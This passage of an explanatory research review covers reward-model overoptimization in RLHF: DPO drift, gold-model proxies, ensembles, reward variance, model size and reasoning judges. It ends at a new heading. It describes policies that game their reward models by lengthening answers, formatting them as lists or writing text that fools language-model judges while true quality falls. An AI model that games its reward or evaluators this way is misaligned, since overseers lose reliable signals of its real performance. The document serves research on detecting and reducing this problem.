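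The cause differs from that in ordinary RLHF, because DPO's loss only constrains the responses in the dataset. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, and the data contains one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. The loss is lowest whenever the first two answers are equally likely, whether the three probabilities are 50%, 50% and 0% or 1%, 1% and 98%. The policy can therefore put nearly all its probability on an answer that appears in no comparison. Rafailov and colleagues saw this kind of drift with all three methods in a small artificial task.

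Model size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' policy experiment. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was much less prone to it. This makes sense because a DPO policy is also its own reward model, and larger reward models are harder to exploit. The smaller models' implied rewards also depended more on response length. Correcting for length didn't stop the overoptimization, so length can't have been the only weakness.

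### Is a gold model a good stand-in for people?

Stiennon and colleagues found overoptimization when human labellers judged the policy's outputs. The exact curves of quality against optimization come mostly from experiments that use a gold reward model in place of human judges, and these models differ from people in ways that probably make the problem look milder.

A gold model only measures how far the proxy's scores depart from its own. If labellers choose answers that merely look right, the gold model learns that error too, and its score won't fall when a policy exploits the error. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Their riddle is a small example, since the gold model scored the pothole answer above the sponge answer.

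The gold model and the proxies may also share mistakes because they come from similar starting models. Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 architecture for all their models, so larger proxies could do better partly because they resemble the gold model. Aouad and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using a Llama gold model with Qwen proxies.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured the effect of shared pretraining. They pretrained T5 language models from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model into a reward model five times, using the same human comparisons. The 25 reward models of each size had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16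 responses, they gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time.

Reward models also overrated responses selected by other reward models from the same pretraining run. They scored these responses much higher than reward models from different runs did, and the gap persisted at the largest size, 3 billion parameters. An evaluator that shares a starting model with the proxy will therefore tend to miss overoptimization. Bai and colleagues had checked for overoptimization by training two reward models on separate halves of their data, using one to train the policy and the other to evaluate it. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both reward models started from models with the same pretraining data, so the check may have understated the problem.

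### Fresh comparisons

One remedy is to keep retraining the reward model on comparisons of the policy's latest responses, as Anthropic and Meta did. Gao and colleagues' formula gives an optimistic estimate of the benefit. Suppose training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model that has the same a and b. The total gold score is

k · (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d + b log k).

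The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high. With three rounds, the 1.48 in the earlier example becomes 4.4. This calculation assumes that every round offers as much room for improvement as the first, which can't remain true indefinitely.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF in a simulation with a gold model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but it never disappeared. The improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was the most robust approach, although it left less room for optimization.

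The best evidence with human labellers is still Bai and colleagues' three-round experiment, in which including later comparisons improved the policy even though the total number of comparisons stayed the same. Stiennon and colleagues also used fresh comparisons. Their final reward model's data included more than 8,000 pairs in which both summaries came from policies trained against the previous version.

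The drawback is the cost of new human labels and a new training run for each round, as the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out. To choose which comparisons to collect, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained several reward models and selected responses the models disagreed about, but this did no better than random selection, according to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026).

### Ensembles

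Several reward models can also score responses together, in what researchers call an ensemble. If one of them wrongly loves a bad response, the others may not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining five scores. Suppose the five reward models give one response 2.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and all give another response 0.5:

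| Method | Response with one very high score | Response with five equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The mean picks the response that a single model overrates. The other two methods pick the response on which the models agree.

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design but flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among people. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, the two cautious methods did not overoptimize, but the mean did. With noisy labels, all three achieved gold scores up to about 75% higher than the average single reward model. With PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final quality. The ensembles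 still helped with the largest reward models tested, which had 1.3 billion parameters, so their benefit adds to that of size.

Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human comparisons, got less encouraging results. On Reddit summaries, they measured how often a larger reward model scored the best-of-n choice above the supervised model's summary. It did so 85.3% of the time for single reward models, 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretraining run and 90% for ensembles with five separate pretraining runs. Separate pretraining also helped most in reinforcement learning. But few developers can afford to pretrain a model five times, and Coste and colleagues used the cheaper kind of ensemble, which shares a pretrained model.

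Some failures remained even when the ensemble members were pretrained separately. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against an ensemble, about half of its answers were lists, compared with 8% of the responses in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so a cautious method had no disagreement to penalise.

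*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains the difference mathematically. If the reward models' errors average out to zero, the policy's expected gold score approaches the best possible score at a rate of 1/√n as the number of reward models n grows. Errors they all share don't average out, however many models there are. Coste and colleagues' random label flips gave their reward models no consistent mistake to learn, which probably helped the ensembles. Real labellers have consistent tastes, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, and all the reward models learn them from the same comparisons. Correcting a shared error requires new information, such as comparisons in which labellers see the overlong summaries and reject them.

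## Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Leaderboards such as RewardBench rank reward models by accuracy. A developer who chooses a top-ranked model assumes that a more accurate reward model will also train a better policy. Testing this directly requires training a policy with each candidate, which is too expensive to do routinely. The few teams that have tried it found that accuracy predicts results much better for best-of-n sampling than for reinforcement learning.

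### Choosing responses and training on them

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, not the gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model, which ranks every response correctly, is therefore always optimal for best-of-n because it picks the best response available.

Even when reward models are imperfect, their accuracy can predict how well they choose among answers. In *RewardBench 2*, a supervised fine-tuned Tulu 3 8B model wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models picked one. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. Of the benchmark's six domains, factuality was the best predictor.

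The benchmark was much less useful for PPO. The researchers trained the same Tulu model against 17 reward models and averaged its scores on nine tests. The model started at 54.1, and a version trained with DPO scored 60.3. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all produced policies about as good as the DPO version. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different starting model than the policy. These results use the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which may hide differences in how soon the policies began to deteriorate.

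In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models performed about equally well in best-of-n sampling, but policies trained with PPO against two of them quickly got worse because of overoptimization.

Even best-of-n results can be hard to predict when users' preferences differ. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its rankings correlated at only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, and two other personalised benchmarks did worse.

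### Why the gaps between scores matter

Razin and colleagues argue that the speed of reinforcement learning depends on how much the scores vary over the responses the policy actually writes. They measure this with the reward variance,

Var = E[(r(x, y) − r̄(x))²],

where y is a response sampled from the policy and r̄(x) is the policy's average score on the prompt. This equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two sampled responses.

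Suppose a policy gives one of three responses to a prompt, and two reward models score them as follows:

| Response | Probability | "Wide" reward model | "Narrow" reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Best | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |

Both reward models rank the responses identically, but the reward variance is about 0.20 for the wide model and 0.02 for the narrow one. The narrow model gives nearly the same reward to the two responses that make up 98% of the policy's output.

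The effect on training is easiest to see in a policy that has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each response. Raising a logit makes its response more likely. Training changes each logit at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − r̄).

With the wide model, the average score is 0.461, so the good response's logit rises at 0.49 × 0.439, or 0.215. With the narrow model, the average score is 0.025, and the best response's logit changes fastest, rising at 0.02 × 0.975, or 0.0195. If the wide model's scores are the true quality, quality at first rises about 70 times faster with the wide model.

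Razin and colleagues prove three general results:

- **Low variance makes learning slow.** The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. A variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum 10 times longer. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's own score.
- **Accuracy doesn't guarantee speed.** For any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that improves true quality arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it quickly. The inaccurate one can do this by scoring one good response far above everything else, even if it misorders nearly all the other pairs.
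- **The best reward model depends on the policy.** Suppose two reward models each give a high score to a different excellent response and the same low score to everything else. Each works well for a policy that already writes its high-scoring response fairly often, and gives almost no signal to a policy that doesn't.

All three proofs assume exact gradients and infinitely small training steps. The first covers ordinary language models, but the other two cover only policies with a separate logit for each response. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so the second result doesn't imply that accurate reward models usually train policies slowly.

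Multiplying every score by 10 would raise the variance a hundredfold, but scaling isn't an easy fix. Real training estimates the gradient from a few samples. With eight samples per prompt, the best response in the example would be missing from the samples 85% of the time, and the narrow model's scores would then differ by at most 0.01. Multiplying those scores would amplify any noise as well as the signal. Razin and colleagues tried scaling in preliminary experiments, and it didn't change the trends. In their main experiments, they put all the reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

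### A test with a known true reward

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated the scores of ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its labels and varied the share of training pairs from the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking the gaps between the true rewards without changing their order.

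| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

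The perfectly accurate reward model with small gaps between its scores for different responses improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate ones did. During the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models improved quality more than the true reward did. With longer training, quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell.

After one epoch, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality, while accuracy on UltraFeedback had one of −0.51. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. But there were so few reward models that the one designed to be both accurate and slow strongly affects these numbers. The five trained normally rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own responses, so we can't tell from them which matters more.

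The finding with the clearest practical use is that how reward models rank on accuracy can depend on whose responses they are tested on. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback was the most accurate of the five on that dataset and the least accurate on the policy's responses. Reward models with this pattern produced poor policies and tended to cause overoptimization. A leaderboard can also rank such a model too highly, because its test responses come from models other than the policy.

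Razin and colleagues also trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model differed from policy to policy and wasn't always the most accurate one. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy. High variance makes training faster, and policies trained with this model made the largest gains in the reward it assigned, but their true quality didn't rise to match because the model was too inaccurate.

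### When a wrong score helps

The three-response example turns out differently if training goes on for longer. This table follows the policy's average true quality, measuring time in the units of the logit equation:

| Training time | Wide reward model | Narrow reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The wide model quickly makes the good response dominant, and the best response becomes even rarer. The policy then stops improving at a quality of about 0.9. The narrow model scores the good response so low that only the best one gains probability, so the policy improves slowly at first but ends up better.

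*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough. A reward model that wrongly gives a mediocre response a low score can therefore improve training. The proof uses exact gradients and a single prompt, so it doesn't account for the difficulty of sampling a very rare response.

They found a similar effect in a real model. They trained Qwen3 1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting with a verb, and gave half the reward for following only one. When one instruction was much easier than the other, the model sometimes learned only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that followed both could then teach it both, but this didn't always work, and partial credit was sometimes better.

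Other errors make little difference. The score of a response hardly matters if the policy almost never writes it. A wrong score below the policy's average usually does no harm either, because training is already making that response less likely. Shang and colleagues therefore adjusted the accuracy measure so that it doesn't count a misranked pair as an error when the worse response scores below the policy's average.

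In a test that trained four policies with 13 reward models each, the adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accounting for which errors are harmless wasn't enough to predict which reward model would train the best policy.

### What human voters preferred

Both teams used ArmoRM as the true reward in their main experiments. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes instead. They sampled 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for each of 8,000 prompts and scored them all with nine reward models. For each reward model, they made 8,000 pairs by marking its highest-scoring response to every prompt as preferred and a lower-ranked one as rejected, then trained a separate copy of Llama on those pairs with DPO.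 They then collected 12,190 votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots.

| Reward model | Parameters | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene | 70B | 1216 |
| Athene | 8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2 | 7B | 1204 |
| OffsetBias | 8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM | 8B | 1189 |
| None (original Llama) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 | 8B | 1176 |
| Skywork, Gemma 2 | 27B | 1173 |
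| InternLM2 | 20B | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 | 340B | 1172 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the bottom four policies are not measurably different from the original model. The best and worst policies are 44 points apart, which means voters would prefer the best one about 56% of the time. ArmoRM came fifth of the nine, which is a reason to be cautious about experiments that treat its scores as the truth.

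Accuracy at predicting earlier Chatbot Arena votes was the best single predictor of these results, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues focused on each reward model's weakest categories of prompt, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weakness in the reward model. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results. This doesn't show that higher RewardBench scores generally lead to worse policies, because the nine reward models were mostly chosen for their high scores on it, and ranking strong models that differ only slightly is a harder test.

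Using DPO also favours accuracy, because the reward models only ranked responses to make the training pairs, and the size of the gaps between their scores had no effect. The experiment therefore can't test the argument about reward variance, but it does show that accuracy matters when measured on the right comparisons.

### Larger reward models

The 340-billion-parameter reward model came last, but the nine differed in training data and starting model as well as size. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of size better by using the same recipe to train reward models from Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. RewardBench scores rose with size, from 92.0 to 95.2. The researchers then used each reward model to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy.

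The policy trained with the largest reward model, which has 72 billion parameters, scored best on Arena Hard after a correction for style. The policy trained with the smallest learned to raise its reward by writing longer answers, so its score depended heavily on that correction. Response lengths stayed much steadier with the largest reward model. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME was also about 3 percentage points higher with the largest model, or roughly one more of the 30 problems. Results on code differed by less than 1%.

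These gains came with only a 3-point rise in RewardBench score, and a higher score didn't always mean a better policy. Wang and colleagues suspect that once scores pass 90, further gains matter less than how easily a policy can exploit the reward model. The smaller reward models gave noisier rewards and, unlike the largest, needed extra measures such as a KL penalty to keep training stable. This fits the finding from gold-model experiments that a policy can be optimized further against a larger reward model before quality falls.

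Even a good reward model can be unsuitable for some prompts. In early experiments, including mathematics prompts in RLHF lowered AIME accuracy by 2%, so the researchers left mathematics to a later stage that used a program to check answers.

*Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) found a similar benefit from larger reward models when it used Qwen2.5 Instruct models to train a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer questions about images. On V*, a test of finding small details in images, the policy scored 69.1 before training. It reached 80.1 with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, 85.9 with 14 billion, 88.0 with 32 billion and 90.1 with 72 billion. Even the smallest reward model added 11 points, and most of the further gain came from doubling its size to 14 billion.

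An earlier study was less encouraging. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained a 9-billion-parameter GLM4 policy using reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters. Both reward models had learned from the same data. With PPO and four responses per prompt, the results were:

| Test | Before PPO | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 48.2 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
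| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 21.0 | 24.0 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.3 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.4 | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| Average | 50.7 | 52.3 | 53.5 |

PPO with the smaller reward model added 1.6 points, and using the larger one added another 1.2, which increased the improvement by three-quarters. Hou and colleagues call this benefit modest, and 1.2 points is small in absolute terms. With 16 responses per prompt, the larger model's advantage fell to 0.6 points.

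The larger reward model helped more in best-of-n than in PPO. It could pick out better answers than the policy learned to write, so the training method was part of what limited the policy. The policy's reward also kept rising long after its test results had levelled off.

On AlignBench, a Chinese test of chat quality, the smaller reward model gave clearly better results. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have fitted noise in the preference labels. Response length is another possible explanation, since the smallest reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* also looked much better without a correction for style. Differences in the preference data could matter too, and neither study tested them separately.

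Larger policies gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 for a 200-billion-parameter one. The larger policy had less room to improve and may also have made mistakes that the reward model couldn't detect. The trend persisted with a 200-billion-parameter reward model, so it can't be explained only by the reward model being smaller than the policy.

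## What changes when the reward model writes out its judgement?

A scalar reward model reads a response once and outputs a number without writing out any reasoning. A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to produce text and uses it to give a verdict. Before deciding, it can solve the problem itself, list criteria or point to a mistake. Written reasoning usually raises accuracy on fixed tests, but the evidence on whether it helps train a better policy is mixed.

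### From prompt to verdict

A generative reward model receives an ordinary prompt containing the user's question, two responses and an instruction to finish with "A" or "B". A verdict-only judge writes just the letter. For the question about the sky, a reasoning judge might first write that short wavelengths scatter more than long ones and that one response has this backwards, then choose the other.

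Let z_A and z_B be the numbers that the output layer gives to the two letters. If the judge can only answer A or B, then

P(A) = σ(z_A − z_B).

When the judge compares two responses, it produces a number for each, as in the Bradley–Terry model, but each number depends on both responses. The judge can therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is impossible when each response is scored separately. It can also favour whichever response comes first, so developers often run the comparison twice with the order swapped.

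Other generative reward models grade each response separately, which takes less compute during reinforcement learning. With eight responses to a prompt, grading takes eight judgements, while comparing every pair takes 28. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that training a policy with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a judge that graded responses separately. The grades were whole numbers from 0 to 9, so the researchers averaged them, weighted by the judge's probabilities, to get a finer reward. A judge that puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 gives a reward of 7.4.

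### Training the judge

A verdict-only judge can learn by supervised fine-tuning, which minimises −log P(correct letter). Comparisons don't come with written reasoning to imitate, so reasoning judges usually learn by reinforcement learning. The judge writes several judgements of the same pair, and each one receives a reward if its verdict matches the label.

Most teams use an algorithm called GRPO, which takes each judgement's reward, subtracts the average for the group of judgements on the same pair, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight judgements are right, each right one gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight agree, they all get zero and the judge learns nothing from that pair. The reward depends only on the verdict, so a judgement that reaches the right verdict through bad reasoning gets the same reward as a sound one. Before using GRPO, developers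 can train the judge to imitate judgements written by a stronger model, which is called distillation.

A reward model that writes out its judgement uses the starting model's abilities more directly than one with a scalar head. A scalar head has to learn from comparisons how to predict quality from the hidden state, whereas a chat model can already give a rough verdict when prompted and can apply the problem-solving it learned in earlier training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that Bradley–Terry models, which can't reason, tend to learn surface features that happen to correlate with the labels. However, Krumdick and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o's own answers suggests that writing out a judgement doesn't supply knowledge the model lacks.

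### DeepSeek-GRM: combining several judgements

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a generative reward model that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek built on Gemma 2 27B. For each prompt, the model writes its own principles for judging, criticises the responses using them, and grades each response from 1 to 10. DeepSeek first trained it on the model's own successful judgements, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for ranking the best response first and −1 otherwise.

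Sampling makes each written judgement slightly different, so the model can judge the same responses several times and add up the grades. If answer A gets 7, 8 and 7 while answer B gets 7, 5 and 6, the first judgement is a tie but the totals are 22 and 18. A scalar model would give the same score every time. The researchers also trained a second reward model to identify unreliable judgements, and added up only the grades from the better half.

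They trained a scalar Bradley–Terry model on the same base with compatible data, which makes this a fairly direct comparison:

| Test | Scalar | One judgement | 32 judgements | 32, keeping the better half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.0 | 88.5 | 90.4 |
| PPE, human preference | 68.3 | 64.7 | 65.3 | 67.2 |
| PPE, correctness | 66.7 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 63.2 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
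| Average | 68.6 | 69.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

A single written judgement gained only 1.3 points on average. The scalar model stayed ahead on both PPE tests, even against 32 filtered judgements. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that scalar models pick up hidden features of correct answers, while a generative model needs stronger reasoning to check the answers. The PPE results complicate the view in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that generative reward models generalise better to unfamiliar data. The second reward model, which added the last 1.8 points, was also a scalar model.

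The modest gain from voting also suggests that the judgements share many of their errors. If a judge were right 68% of the time and its errors were independent, a majority of five would be right 81% of the time. Still, on RewardBench, 32 judgements from the 27-billion-parameter model roughly matched the performance of a 671-billion-parameter version trained the same way.

### RM-R1: reasoning before the verdict

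Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained judges to use different methods for different types of question. For mathematics or code, the judge solves the problem first and compares both responses with its own solution. For chat, it writes a weighted list of criteria and applies them. For the main versions, they started with Qwen2.5 Instruct models, trained them to imitate about 8,700 judgements by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, and then used reinforcement learning on 64,000 comparisons.

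| Reward model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 7B | Reasoning | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 73.9 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 77.5 |
| RM-R1 32B | Reasoning | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| Same 32B model and data | Verdict only | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | Scalar | 93.8 | 67.3 | 60.2 | 73.8 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | Scalar | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |

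The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 scored 7.4 points higher than a scalar model of similar size, but the 7-billion-parameter version scored 3.6 points lower than its scalar counterpart. The scalar models were trained on different data. Chen and colleagues found that in about 30% of the older Skywork collection, every rejected response contained a formatting marker that the preferred responses lacked. They removed those pairs before training RM-R1, but a scalar model trained on them could have learned to detect the marker.

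The verdict-only version is a better control. The reasoning version scored 3.8 points higher, but it also learned from two stronger models' judgements, so the difference may not come from reasoning alone. Across the three sizes tested, the full training improved larger models more, which fits the idea that reasoning relies on abilities the base model already has.

Results with a different starting model support the same idea. Chen and colleagues also used Qwen models that had already been trained on 800,000 examples from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. At 7 billion parameters, the judge gained its starting model's strength in mathematics, and its accuracy on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs rose from 67.0% to 83.9%. But its score on RMB, which tests general helpfulness and safety, fell from 66.4 to 55.1.

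A judge's written reasoning can also be superficial. In one example, a judge trained with reinforcement learning alone chose a list of 11 symptoms of sickle-cell disease because it was comprehensive and well organised. RM-R1 gave accuracy the most weight, identified some of the symptoms as atypical, and chose the other answer.

Training on better comparisons can matter more than written reasoning. On RM-Bench's hard setting, the best 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 scored 76.7, while Liu, Zeng and colleagues' newer 8-billion-parameter scalar Skywork model scored 86.5. This gap suggests that a reward model can reach high benchmark accuracy without writing out its reasoning.

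### The price of a written judgement

A scalar model needs one pass through the network for each response, while a reasoning judge needs another pass for every token it writes. Liu, Yu and colleagues measured how accuracy grows with length by training Qwen3 8B judges to imitate a larger model at three levels of effort. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

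| Effort | Average reasoning tokens | Agreement with the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

A smaller judge that wrote nearly a thousand tokens of reasoning scored 1.5 points higher than a 14-billion-parameter judge that wrote none, which reached 87.8. During policy training, the reasoning judges used 32 GPUs, the same number as the policy.

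Running the judge on one batch of responses while the policy writes the next can hide much of the delay, as Chen and colleagues point out, but it doesn't reduce the computing required. Limiting the length of judgements can make them less accurate. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a cap of 4,096 tokens lowered the judge's score on the JudgeBench benchmark from 88.3 to 83.7 because some judgements were cut off before the verdict.

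### Judges as trainers of creative writers

Accuracy on fixed pairs does not reliably predict how well a reward model trains a policy, whether the model is scalar or generative. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and used them to train story-writing policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

The gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with readers' votes as labels. It gave only verdicts and agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labelled about 21,800 pairs to train the smaller judges. At each size, supervised fine-tuning trained one judge to give only a verdict, and GRPO trained another to reason.

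Each policy wrote two new stories per prompt, and a judge compared them in both orders. The researchers discarded pairs whose two verdicts cancelled out and trained the policy on the rest with DPO. Every ten steps they saved new stories, and the gold evaluator compared these to give each stage of training an Elo rating.

On fixed data, the reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. As trainers, the verdict-only judges did better in seven of eight matched settings:

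| Policy | Judge | Verdict-only lead in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead of 126 points means the gold evaluator would prefer the verdict-only policy's stories about 67% of the time. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero. The intervals cover only uncertainty from the stored comparisons, not how much the results would change if the researchers retrained the models.

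Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peaks, by an average of 130 points compared with 60. In separate comparisons with 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at 961 and the one trained with the reasoning judge at 803. The reasoning judge's policy then fell to 501 while that judge's rating of it kept rising, which is the usual pattern of overoptimization.

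Further training could make a reasoning judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. A 4-billion-parameter judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 training steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the 250-step version produced a better policy.

Raychev and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on the DPO loss. Let Δ be how much training has raised the log probability of the better story relative to the worse one. The loss is −log σ(βΔ) with the right label and −log σ(−βΔ) with the wrong one, so a mistake changes the loss by βΔ. The effect on the policy's weights depends on the pair, so two equally accurate judges can change the weights in different directions if they mislabel different pairs, especially as the policy starts writing stories unlike the judges' training data. The researchers didn't measure whether this happened.

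### Larger judges still helped

With a 4-billion-parameter policy, peak ratings for verdict-only judges rose from 1488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1549 with 8 billion and 1719 with 14 billion, so using a judge larger than the policy still helped. Reasoning judges improved less steadily, peaking at 1507 with 8 billion parameters and 1451 with 14 billion.

Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula to the average of each run's five best ratings. With verdict-only judges, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points, and doubling the policy's size with a gain of 176. With reasoning judges, the corresponding gains were 116 and 119. These estimates are rough because the formula has six coefficients and the study had only 16 runs.

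Larger policies started to decline sooner under reasoning judges. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of training. Gao and colleagues saw no such difference between their two policy sizes, but they measured optimization by KL divergence instead of training steps.

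### How far to trust the reversal

The study changed both the judges' format and their training method, so it can't show that the reasoning itself caused the harm. The gold evaluator is also a learned model from the same family as the judges, and it gives verdicts without reasoning, like the judges that did better, so it may have the same preferences as they do. Its ratings didn't reward variety. In the runs with 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge began 94% of its stories with the same line at its peak.

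A follow-up with a different evaluator, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, was inconclusive. It compared 80 pairs of stories from 4-billion-parameter policies at their peaks, and preferred the story from the policy trained with the verdict-only judge in 42. That was 17 of 40 pairs (43%) with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 (63%) with 14-billion-parameter judges, whereas the gold evaluator's Elo gaps imply about 69% and 82%. Both gold figures lie outside the follow-up's 95% intervals, so the verdict-only advantage is probably smaller than the gold ratings suggest, and may not exist for other evaluators.

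The study also covers only creative writing. Liu, Yu and colleagues got the opposite result on general instructions, using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold evaluator and Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The gold evaluator's scores eventually fell for every policy trained with a verdict-only judge, although larger judges delayed the decline and raised the peak. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the scores kept rising. However, the policies achieved their highest scores by producing text that fools language-model judges, so the scores don't show that the answers got better.

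In both studies, the judges that worked best were trained to produce the same kind of output as the gold evaluator, which helps reconcile the results. Liu, Yu and colleagues' successful judges had imitated the gold evaluator's reasoning before reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained judges with reinforcement learning alone, the policies deteriorated as they did with verdict-only judges. Raychev and colleagues also trained their reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, and their gold evaluator had no written reasoning to imitate. Neither study used human judges, so it is still unknown which format is better for pleasing people.

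### Chat models as judges without further training

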